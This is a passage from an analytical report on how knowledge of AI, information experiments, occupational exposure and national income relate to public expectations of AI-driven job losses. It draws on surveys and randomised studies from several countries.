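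The link for writing assistants became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's adjustments, which include how ready people are to adopt new technology. People who know more about AI are generally readier to adopt technology, and this may hide some of their reluctance about AI unless the analysis compares people with similar readiness. The result for chatbots is weaker and depends on the method.

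Careless answers might also explain part of the pattern. For each of the four less popular tools, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it, so someone who clicks at random will look like an unusually heavy user and will also do badly on the test. Inouzhe Valdes mentions the general risk that errors in reported use could be related to knowledge. But Tully and colleagues began this survey with an attention check, and their result for students held when they excluded students who had failed one.

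### People's ratings of their own knowledge

Surveys more often ask people how much they know about AI than test them, and people tend to overrate their knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports that more than half of respondents in a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Yet only three in ten Americans answered every question correctly in Pew's easier test of everyday uses of AI.

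People's ratings of their own AI knowledge also reflect their confidence, and they are likely to feel more confident about things they enjoy and use often. A salesman who chats with an AI all day may call himself an expert without knowing how it was trained. A statistician who does know may rate herself modestly because she is aware of how much researchers still don't understand. People who rate their knowledge highly could therefore be more enthusiastic about AI, even where those who score well on tests of that knowledge are more cautious. The gender gap in the United States is consistent with this: men are more confident than women in using chatbots (22% against 15% are extremely or very confident) and more positive about AI's effects.

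The difference may help explain why research on knowledge and attitudes seems contradictory. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier studies. In one, by Lee and colleagues, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. In another, by Novozhilova and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. Such results may not be comparable if one study tested people's knowledge and another asked them to rate their own.

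### AI experts and the public

In 2024, AI experts in the United States were much less pessimistic about job losses than the American public, the opposite of what we would expect if understanding AI led people to expect job losses. Between August and October of that year, Pew surveyed 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI-related conferences. Stanford HAI compares their answers with the public's.

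| % saying what AI will do to US jobs over 20 years, 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| Not much difference | 33 | 14 |
| More jobs | 19 | 5 |
| Not sure | 10 | 16 |
| *Fewer jobs, among those with a view* | *43* | *77* |

Uncertainty doesn't explain the gap, which widens from 25 points to 34 when people who were not sure are left out. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs than more, by two to one, but among the public the ratio was about 13 to one.

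Experts may be biased in favor of AI, because they earn their living from it and people who expected it to do great harm may have chosen another career. They were not positive about everything, though. Only 11% thought AI would be good for elections, close to the public's 9%, and they largely agreed with the public about the threat to software engineers, whose work is close to their own. Bias could still affect their answers about jobs in particular, because few researchers would like to think that their work will make other people unemployed.

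The experts' own jobs were safe in 2024, which probably also explains some of their calm, but having a secure job doesn't prevent people from expecting losses elsewhere. The Claude users in Anthropic's follow-up survey were more worried about other people's jobs than about their own, and over a third of them put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%.

Experts may expect fewer job losses than the public does because they know more about AI, even though they expect it to spread faster. In forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%, according to Stanford HAI. In Pew's survey, 73% of experts and only 23% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Like the Claude users who hand over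 whole tasks, experts seem to think highly of AI's abilities and worry relatively little about its consequences.

However, forecasting AI's effect on jobs requires an understanding of economics as well as AI. If AI lets one lawyer do the work of two, whether the number of lawyers falls depends on how many more people would hire one at a lower price. Machine learning specialists have no special insight into that. The experts' answers are good evidence that people can understand AI very well without expecting mass job losses, but much weaker evidence that the losses won't happen.

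In Germany, too, experts are more positive than the public, at least about AI in general. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public to rate possible developments from a list of 71, including "AI creates many jobs". On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts' average rating for risk was 19 and the public's was 35. For benefit, the experts' average was 15 and the public's was −5. The experts also thought the developments more likely to happen. Some of these differences may be due to sex and age rather than expertise, because 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. The researchers found the experts through personal contacts and email invitations, and those who replied may not be typical.

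The age of Pew's expert survey is a more serious problem. Anthropic reports that in mid-2025 most Claude users were still having conversations with it, but by June 2026 they were increasingly giving it long tasks to carry out by itself. Experts who saw that change may have become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024, as the public has. If their views had shifted by the same seven points, 46% would now expect fewer jobs. To reach the public's 71%, the experts' share would have had to rise 32 points in less than two years, more than four times as much as the public's did.

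## Experiments that tell people about automation

American workers who use generative AI in their private lives expect it to replace a larger share of jobs than non-users do, by about five percentage points at the median, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. In Japan, users and non-users do not consistently differ. Like other comparisons of users and non-users, this one doesn't show whether using AI made people more worried. Researchers can adjust for industry, age and education, but the two groups may also differ in ways that weren't measured.

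A randomised information experiment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit one sample, and a computer randomly assigns some people to read a fact, a forecast or a story about automation and the rest to read something else or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. With a thousand people in each group, the two groups will contain nearly the same share of programmers, pessimists and keen newspaper readers, and will also be alike in ways nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

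### Forecasts of 14% and 47%

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, ran such an experiment in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. The participants were full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in sales, office, engineering, specialist and creative jobs, which the researchers expected generative AI to affect heavily. The participants first estimated what percentage of current jobs in society generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years.

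One group then read a single sentence saying that a well-known study estimated generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another group read the same sentence with 47% in place of 14%. Both groups then made their estimates again. After dropping people who answered 0% or 100%, the researchers were left with 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

| Average estimate of jobs replaced, % | Before reading | After reading "14%" | After reading "47%" | Gap between groups |
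|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, within 1 year | 16.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| United States, within 5 years | 24.8 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 2.4 |
| United States, within 10 years | 36.4 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| Japan, within 1 year | 11.1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| Japan, within 5 years | 20.8 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
| Japan, within 10 years | 33.6 | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.1 |

The forecasts were 33 points apart, but the groups' ten-year estimates differed by only about three points afterward. The forecast did not change the ten-year estimates of 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese. About a fifth of the Americans moved their one-year estimate in the opposite direction from the forecast.

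The Japanese figures also show why an experiment needs two groups. Japanese workers who read the 47% forecast lowered their ten-year estimate slightly, from an average of about 33.6% to 32.7%, although 47% was well above what most of them had expected. Something other than the forecast probably lowered their estimates, perhaps just thinking about the question a second time. That would have affected both groups, so comparing them removes its effect. Without the second group, the forecast would seem to have reassured people.

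Estimates for the distant future moved more than estimates for next year. Aoki and colleagues suggest that people rely more on experts when they are less certain themselves. But the sentence gave no date, so many people may have assumed it was about the long run.

The participants read a stronger claim than the research supports. The original studies estimated the share of jobs "exposed" to automation, and Aoki and colleagues changed this to "replaced" because they thought people would interpret "exposed" in different ways. The 47% also comes from Frey and Osborne's 2017 study of computerisation in general, published years before ChatGPT. And "replaced" does not mean fewer jobs overall, since people who lose one job may find another that AI helped to create. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much one sentence changes people's estimates, but it doesn't measure the expectation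 of job loss quite as Pew does.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether fear leads people to use AI. Among Japanese workers, 75% of those who read the 47% forecast were willing to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read the 14% forecast. In the United States, 63% of both groups were willing, and many of the other Americans were already using it. So at least in Japan, expecting more jobs to be replaced seems to make some people more willing to use AI.

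### How one fact can alarm one reader and reassure another

A simple formula describes how people revise an estimate when they read a forecast:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (forecast − old estimate)

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the forecast and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. For the ten-year question, Aoki and colleagues used regressions to estimate w at about 0.07 in the United States and 0.11 in Japan.

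In Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs given new evidence, people should give a forecast more weight (a larger w) when they trust its source and less when they are already sure of their own view. The American results fit this. Workers who were confident in their ten-year estimate gave the forecast a weight of about 0.05, compared with about 0.15 for those who were not. Among Americans, engineers, people with high incomes and private users of generative AI also revised their estimates less. In Japan, confidence made a clear difference only to the five-year estimates.

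Suppose Ruth and Daniel work in the same insurance office. Ruth has found AI useful for little besides writing up minutes, and she expects it to replace 4% of jobs within ten years. Daniel's brother has just lost most of his translation work, and Daniel expects 64%. Both read an accurate report of a careful study that estimates 14%, and give that estimate a weight of 0.1.

- Ruth's new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (14 − 4), or 5%.
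- Daniel's new estimate is 64 + 0.1 × (14 − 64), or 59%.

If people's worry rises and falls with their expectations, Ruth is now a little more worried and Daniel a little less. Both understood the report and trusted it equally.

Their average estimate fell from 34% to 32%, so a researcher studying only these two would conclude that the report reassures people. In an office with nine people like Ruth and one like Daniel, the average would rise from 10% to 10.4%, and the researcher would conclude that the same report alarms people. When everyone gives the forecast the same weight, the average rises if it started below the forecast and falls if it started above. Whether learning about AI frightens people therefore depends on what they learn and what they believed before.

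Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found something similar with a different kind of fact. Most people they surveyed in the United States and Germany saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment. The researchers gave a random group scientific information about automation's effects on jobs. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?* (2022), this group learned that automation has had "zero net employment effects", meaning that it has created as many jobs as it has destroyed.

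That was better than most of these people had feared, and on average the information reduced their concerns. But the response depended on what they had believed about the future of work, and the effects on policy preferences and behaviour sometimes went in opposite directions. Someone who had expected automation to create millions of extra jobs, for example, would find "zero" disappointing.

### Facts about the reader's own job

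Facts about a person's own occupation seem to alarm people more reliably. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023), adults in Germany estimated how easily machines could do the work of their occupation. On average they underestimated it, and people in the most automatable occupations underestimated it most. A random group then learned the researchers' figure for their own occupation.

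People in this group became more concerned about their professional future and expected more change at work. Those in highly automatable occupations also became about five percentage points more willing to take further training. The experiment shows how workers react to figures about automation, not whether those figures are accurate.

Economists Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of job loss from automation in their own occupation. The effects came mostly from workers who learned that the probability was higher than they had assumed. These workers changed their views on taxes and government payments and said they were more likely to join a union, but they didn't become more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

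Different expectations for the economy and for themselves may explain why facts about the whole economy reassured people in one experiment and facts about their own jobs worried them in another. Arntz and colleagues found that most people thought automation threatened employment in general, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Sober facts are therefore often better than people expected about the economy and worse than they expected about their own occupation. If so, people's reactions depend less on whether the facts are about themselves or everyone than on how optimistic they already were about each.

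In an experiment with German tax advisers, described in *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar found that employers also underestimated how automatable their work was. When the researchers corrected them, the advisers saw a greater risk of automation, especially in routine roles, and expected higher productivity and better finances, but they did not change their near-term hiring plans.

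A tax adviser who learns that software can prepare a simple return might well conclude that the firm can take on more clients with the same staff, while an employee of the same firm could respond to that information by looking for another job.

### Speeches, videos and dates

Most of what people hear about AI has a point of view. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested text with a point of view on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Before reading anything, about two thirds of participants expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years.

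Participants then read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third combined the two and described the future as uncertain. People could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read.

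People said whether politicians should intervene and gave two reasons, which an AI model classified. The researchers did not ask them again how many jobs AI would destroy or create. The table shows how each group differed from people who read no statement.

| Statement | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Wanted politicians to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.9 points | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | +5.5 points | +4.0 points |
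| Pessimistic | +12.1 points | +6.7 points |

The effects were in the expected direction, but their sizes are surprising. In answer to an open question beforehand, 37% of people gave a pessimistic view of what automation and AI were doing to jobs, and 11% gave an optimistic one. More people therefore held a view that the optimistic statement could change, so the formula suggests that it should have had the larger effect. But the pessimistic statement's effect on mentions of job losses was four times as large.

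People may find bad news more persuasive. But measuring the outcome by what people type also favours bad news, because someone who has just read about job losses has an argument ready to type, whether or not she believes it more strongly than before. The balanced statement offers weak evidence of this, since people who read that AI might do good as well as harm still mentioned job losses more often.

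The effects depended on people's earlier beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced mentions of job losses only among people who started out pessimistic, and the other two increased them mostly among people who started out optimistic. But those optimists cannot account for the whole effect of the pessimistic statement. They made up 11% of the sample, so even if all of them had switched to mentioning job losses, the share of people doing so would have risen by only 11 percentage points.

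None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. A speech about the economy can apparently make people think about job losses without making them feel that their own job is at risk. How much people knew about AI also made no significant difference to the results.

In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain to watch a video of about two minutes on research into AI's productivity benefits, research into its potential to displace workers, or general facts about AI companies (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2026). Over 70% of the managers felt positive about AI, more than half expected it to help workers do their jobs, and only 13% expected it to displace workers.

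The displacement video made managers less willing to adopt or promote AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who watched it scored below the average of the group that saw the general facts, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They also planned for fewer staff, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI keener to promote it.

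This fits the idea that people respond to what is new to them. Managers whose teams used AI every week already believed that it raised productivity, but were less familiar with the evidence on displacement. The researchers measured managers' staffing plans rather than their expectations of national job losses from AI, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about public opinion on jobs. Still, the fall in staffing plans suggests that warnings about job losses could discourage some hiring even where AI has not replaced anyone.

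In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date. Taken together, the three texts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but nearer dates did not generally cause more concern than distant ones.

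UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. In terms of the formula, a startling forecast is far from what people believe, but they may give it so little weight that it changes their views less than a modest one would. This explanation is plausible but far from certain, because each group had only about 600 people and the three dates may have had similar effects even though only one was statistically significant.

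The experiment also doesn't fully support the university's headline. People whose worry barely changes when they read about 2026 may already have been quite worried. AI has improved so much since March 2024 that 2030 may now be the date people find credible.

### One paragraph and years of news

Participants in these experiments spent at most a few minutes on the information, which might be a sentence, three paragraphs or a two-minute video. Almost all the researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards. A participant who has just read "47%" may give a higher number because the figure is fresh in her mind, or because she thinks the researchers want a higher number. She may also have forgotten the figure by later that day.

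Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene, or in which policies they preferred. The smaller sample could have missed a modest lasting effect, and in the meantime Donald Trump had won the US election and Germany's government had collapsed. Still, a single speech does not seem to have much lasting effect. Battiston and colleagues interpret earlier research as suggesting that the effects of facts may last longer than those of political statements.

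Years of news could change a person's estimate much more than one paragraph does. If Daniel read ten separate forecasts of 14%, and each closed a tenth of the remaining gap between his estimate and the forecast, about 35% of the gap (0.9 to the power of 10) would be left. His estimate would fall from 64% to about 31%. But ten articles often repeat the same study, which a careful reader should not count ten times. People also forget, become surer of their views as they get older, and choose what to read, so Daniel may read an alarming article in full but only the headline of a reassuring one.

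Participants had also been reading about AI for years before the experiments. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more item, which could be very small even if the earlier coverage had a large effect. They can't show whether years of news explain much of a country's pessimism. To find out, researchers would need to change what people read for months, for instance by paying a random group to subscribe to a newspaper that covers AI closely.

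Most of the experiments on generative AI date from 2024, when fewer Americans expected job losses than do now. Newer results should come from *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment with a start date of June 16, 2026. It randomly assigns people to watch one of three videos, and the first main outcome it lists is their expectations for the labour market.

A more serious limitation for comparing richer and poorer publics is that all the participants lived in high-income countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, Italy and Britain. None lived in Kenya, India or Indonesia, where many people had heard nothing about AI in 2025. News about AI might move opinion more in countries where many people have no firm view, since unsure Americans gave a forecast about three times as much weight as confident Americans did. But the results from Japan are a reason for caution. Only about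 a third of workers there were confident in their ten-year estimates, compared with over three quarters of Americans, yet the same two forecasts left almost the same gap in both countries.

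## Workers whose jobs AI could do

AI could do most of a translator's tasks but few of a roofer's, so the two could read the same article about AI and reasonably draw different conclusions about their own future. If people in jobs more exposed to AI expect more job losses, this could help explain why people in richer countries, where office work is more common, are more pessimistic.

### From tasks to countries

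Researchers calculate an occupation's exposure to AI by splitting it into tasks, scoring how well AI could do each task and averaging the scores. They calculate a country's exposure by averaging across occupations, weighting each by its share of employment.

Most researchers take their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do and how important each task is. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, describes several ways to score the tasks. Some researchers ask experts or workers, some compare tasks with the wording of patents, and some ask an AI model what it can do. An AI model's answers may overstate its abilities. Workers may misjudge the technology out of fear, which is a particular problem here because an index built partly on workers' fears will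 correlate with the fears that surveys measure.

In a widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), a task is exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Other researchers score each task's exposure from 0 to 1. If a clerk spends 40% of her time writing letters (scored 0.8), 40% answering enquiries (0.6) and 20% filing paper (0.2), her occupation's average score, weighted by time, is 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.04, or 0.6.

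The formula for a country is

country exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of employment × exposure score)

Here it is for two invented economies, one consisting mostly of offices and the other mostly of farms and street trade.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Office economy, % of workers | Farm economy, % of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.60 | 20 | 2 |
| Managers and professionals | 0.40 | 40 | 8 |
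| Shop workers and street traders | 0.30 | 15 | 30 |
| Builders, drivers and factory workers | 0.15 | 22 | 20 |
| Farmers | 0.10 | 3 | 40 |
| *Country exposure* | | *0.36* | *0.20* |

A clerk has the same score in both economies, so the whole gap comes from how many people do each job.

Published estimates usually give the percentage of workers whose occupation scores above some cut-off. This is the same formula with scores above the cut-off rounded to 1 and the rest to 0. With a cut-off of 0.25, 75% of workers in the office economy and 40% in the farm economy are exposed. With a cut-off of 0.35, the figures are 60% and 10%. Changing only the cut-off makes the office economy look six times as exposed as the farm economy instead of about twice as exposed.

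### Estimates by income group

In *Gen-AI*, a January 2024 discussion note from the International Monetary Fund, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues predicted that advanced economies would feel both the benefits and the harms of AI sooner than poorer ones, mainly because more people in advanced economies do mental work.

The ILO built a newer index in 2025 with Poland's National Research Institute. It covers nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, and its scores combine a survey of 1,640 workers with expert reviews and AI models' ratings. On this index, 34% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with 25% in upper-middle-income, 20% in lower-middle-income and 11% in low-income countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied the same scores to employment data from 135 countries and got about 32% for high-income countries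 and 15% for low-income ones.

About a quarter of workers worldwide are in jobs exposed to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest exposure category, according to *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025). eTrade for all points out that all these figures are upper limits on how many jobs AI could affect.

### Jobs AI may replace and jobs it may assist

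A job's risk depends on both the average score of its tasks and how much those scores vary. AI might write up a psychologist's notes, but she would still have to listen to the patient, so it is more likely to assist her than to replace her. A data-entry clerk whose tasks all score 0.7 has no task that is similarly hard to automate. The ILO's researchers therefore use both the average and the variation to sort exposed occupations into four levels. AI is more likely to assist workers in the two lower levels ("augmentation") and to replace those in the two upper ones ("automation"). Worldwide, about 17% of jobs are in the lower two levels and 8% in the upper two.

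The newest official figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026) gives its main estimates:

| % of jobs | High-income countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| Could become meaningfully more productive | 18.7 | 16.2 |

If no job is in both rows, the totals are 32.9% and 20.7%, and automation accounts for about four fifths of the gap. Rich and poor countries differ far more in the share of jobs AI threatens than in the share it could help. This fits the idea that exposure makes richer publics pessimistic. It also explains the hopeful tone of the World Bank press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The release suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade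 what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve things like electricity, internet access and skills.

According to Gmyrek and colleagues, about 17% of working women and 11% of working men in high-income countries face automation risk, compared with 10% and 6% in upper-middle-income countries. The main reason for the gap in automation risk is clerical work, and women do much of it.

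They also think standard indexes exaggerate exposure in poorer countries by assuming that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. Skills surveys from 46 countries show that workers in developing countries do less analytical work, even in highly exposed occupations. If the street traders in the farm economy score 0.15 instead of 0.30 because they keep no stock records and don't write to suppliers, the country's exposure falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Many exposed workers are also offline. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access. The real gap between rich and poor countries is therefore probably wider than in the headline figures, at least for now.

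These figures do not forecast unemployment. The index's developers wrote in 2025 that "few jobs consist of tasks that are fully automatable with current AI technology" (quoted in UN News, 2025), and they thought AI was most likely to transform jobs. AI has improved since, so many scores would probably be higher today. But even a perfectly accurate score would not account for what AI costs or whether customers would buy more of a service if it became cheaper. Jobs that AI would "assist" are not necessarily safe either, because a firm may need fewer staff if they work faster.

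### From robots to language models

Industrial robots are good at repeating a physical movement in a controlled place, such as welding the same seam on every car door. Language models can draft contracts and summarise meetings, so the jobs at risk have shifted towards office work.

The change shows in the correlation between exposure and wages across occupations. The ILO gives a correlation of −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 index of computerisation, meaning that badly paid occupations looked most at risk, and +0.42 for the language-model index by Eloundou and colleagues. Frey and Osborne had relied on machine-learning experts, who assumed that machines would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work. The difference depends on what the researchers measured as well as when. Felten and colleagues published an index of AI exposure in 2018, well before ChatGPT, and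 it has the highest correlation, +0.54, because they asked which human abilities AI overlaps with rather than which occupations machines could take over.

*Fear of robots at work* (Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal, 2017) analysed a 2012 survey of 11,206 people in 20 European countries and found that people feared robots more if robots were more likely to harm their economic position. People with better occupations, more years of study or experience of using a robot at work were less afraid, according to a summary in *Fear of Robots and Life Satisfaction*.

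If people worry more when AI could do more of their work, educated office workers should by now be more worried than they used to be, and perhaps more worried than manual workers.

### Are exposed workers more afraid?

At first, US workers in industries more exposed to AI saw less risk to their jobs from it than other workers did. Pew Research Center (2023) reported this in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out.

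More recent studies mostly find the opposite. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24% of workers in Britain expected to lose out from AI in their own work, while 10% expected to gain. These expectations correlated with experts' scores of how exposed jobs are to AI, but education, gender, age and sector also mattered.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. People who don't use AI at work were asked this question only in the last round, so the comparison covers fewer than the full 25,100 workers.

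The averages seem too high to take literally. In a separate survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, US workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. Some people probably answer "50%" when they have no idea. But that should affect both groups, so the five-point gap is more trustworthy than either average.

Makridis also found more fear of displacement among US workers in jobs more exposed to AI, in Gallup's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. The gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. By then, about 19% of all workers thought it somewhat or very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Among Anthropic's Claude users, the most exposed 25% mentioned worry about displacement three times as often as the least exposed 25%, according to Nemko Digital's *AI Job Displacement Concerns Rise as Anthropic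 Survey Links AI Exposure* (2026).

Highly exposed workers in Western Europe, by contrast, tend to expect AI to improve their earnings and employment prospects, according to the abstract of *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Part of the conflict with the American surveys may come from differences in the questions, since a tax lawyer could expect AI to raise her fees and still see a one-in-five chance of losing her job. But the American surveys asked about something close to employment prospects, so the disagreement there looks real. Western Europeans might have better job protection, or workers may have become more pessimistic since that study.

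Using AI may explain part of the link between exposure and fear. In a survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers who use AI at work put their chance of losing their job at 25% on average, against 18% for those who don't. Among users in the same broad occupation and with similar demographics, ten more hours of AI use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The more fearful half of users were more likely than the less fearful half to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). The researchers think people become afraid when they see AI do the core of their job, and are less troubled when it tidies up their emails. That is plausible, but fear may also lead people to practise with AI more.

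How exposed workers' jobs are to AI leaves much of the variation in their fear of job loss unexplained. In Makridis's study, workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing were about six to seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that Democrats in the United States have slightly more exposed jobs than Republicans (0.459 against 0.433 at the end of 2025) and were about one percentage point more likely to think their job would be eliminated. Such a small difference in exposure gives little reason to expect a much larger difference in fear.

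### Has worry moved to the educated?

The best evidence comes from *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* by Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026), who asked a panel of about 1,300 US household heads the same questions in December 2024 and a year later. The share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. It rose from zero to 14% among people with doctorates, and from zero to more than 11% among those with professional degrees, such as doctors and lawyers.

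The reversal predicts this result, but the result rests on very few people. If 3% of the panel had doctorates, the 14% would be five or six people out of about 40. The increase also appeared at nearly every level of education, so educated workers seem to have become more worried without other workers becoming less so.

Worry matches exposure to AI less closely when workers are grouped by industry. Workers in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%) were the most worried, though language models are not obviously suited to the work in either industry. Only 2% of workers in educational services were worried, although the ILO lists education among the most exposed fields. Teachers may believe that parents and governments will insist on a human in the classroom even if AI could do many teaching tasks.

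Exposed workers are probably not reacting to layoffs around them. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release and found no statistically significant effect of exposure on job adverts (up to February 2025) or on layoffs (up to November 2025). They did find a significant fall in adverts using an exposure index based largely on observed AI use, but they distrust this result because firms already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI.

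Young people have more reason for concern. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data up to the first half of 2026, uses exposure scores updated for each generation of AI, from chatbots to agents. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of US workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation by which exposure had risen. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations didn't increase, which suggests that firms hired fewer of them rather than fired more. Surveys of workers miss graduates who can't find a first job, but these graduates can still answer Pew's question about jobs in the country.

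### The argument from exposure

The claim that richer countries are more exposed and that their publics therefore expect more job loss depends on four premises:

1. AI could do a larger share of the jobs in richer countries.
2. People in exposed jobs are more afraid of losing them.
3. Fear about one's own job, or about the jobs of people one knows, leads people to expect fewer jobs in the country.
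4. Exposure has much the same effect on people in rich and poor countries.

There is good evidence that richer countries have more exposed jobs. Estimates of the gap vary in size, but all show it in this direction. Correcting for differences in tasks and internet access probably widens it.

There is decent evidence since 2025 that American and British workers whose jobs AI could do are more afraid of losing them, but the evidence for Western Europe is mixed. The effect is modest, perhaps because people underestimate how much of their work machines could do, as Lergetporer and colleagues found in Germany.

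The step from personal fear to national pessimism is the weakest in the argument. In the survey by Bracha and colleagues, 10% of workers feared for their own job, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%, so workers there were less worried than average about their own jobs but more pessimistic about their industry. People evidently don't need to feel threatened to expect job losses. Many of the adults who answer Pew's question also don't have a job.

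Workers' exposure to AI could still affect the opinions of people around them. A retired roofer in Lyon did work that AI could do little of, but his daughter may be a bookkeeper and his neighbour a translator, and French newspapers may write about AI and office work because so many of their readers work in offices. In a farming district of Mali, he would have fewer such neighbours. Exposure seems more likely to shape national opinion this way than through workers' fears for themselves, but the studies here don't measure this effect, since they link a worker's exposure to views about that worker's own prospects.

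It is not known whether exposure affects fear the same way everywhere. Nearly all the studies of fear were done in the United States or Europe, and the exception, Anthropic's survey, covered only people who use Claude. Within Europe, Dekker and colleagues found somewhat more fear of robots in countries with worse economic conditions and weaker protection for employees. If that pattern held worldwide, poverty would raise fear even where exposure is low.

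Comparing graduates across countries would be a good test of whether people are pessimistic because their own jobs are exposed. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, between 32.5% and 37.7% of college graduates are in exposed jobs whatever their country's income group, so the countries differ mainly in how many graduates and office jobs they have. If exposure explains the pessimism, a graduate in Nairobi should expect job losses nearly as often as a graduate in Berlin. TechSpot reports that better-educated people in many middle-income countries are more likely to expect job losses, which is consistent with this. But they are also less likely to answer "not sure", so the comparison would have to include only graduates who have a view.

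## The gap between high-income and middle-income countries

In Pew's 2026 survey, three quarters of Australians and South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, compared with a quarter of Nigerians. Most of the high-income figures in the table appear in АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey.

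| Country | World Bank class | % expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | High income | 76 |
| South Korea | High income | 76 |
| United States | High income | 71 |
| Greece | High income | 68 |
| Canada | High income | 61 |
| Britain | High income | 61 |
| France | High income | 60 |
| Hungary | High income | 50 |
| Japan | High income | 49 |
| *Median of 37 countries* | | *46* |
| Mexico | Middle income | 44 |
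| Nigeria | Middle income | 26 |

The seven most pessimistic countries are all high-income. The overall median falls close to the border between the two groups, with Japan and Hungary just above it and Mexico just below.

Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs (27%) than to destroy them (26%), and that one-point lead could easily be due to sampling error. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure". TechSpot reports that people expecting fewer jobs outnumber those expecting more in 34 of the 37 countries. That count apparently excludes Thailand and the Philippines as well as Nigeria, so the correct number is probably 36.

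### Countries that don't fit

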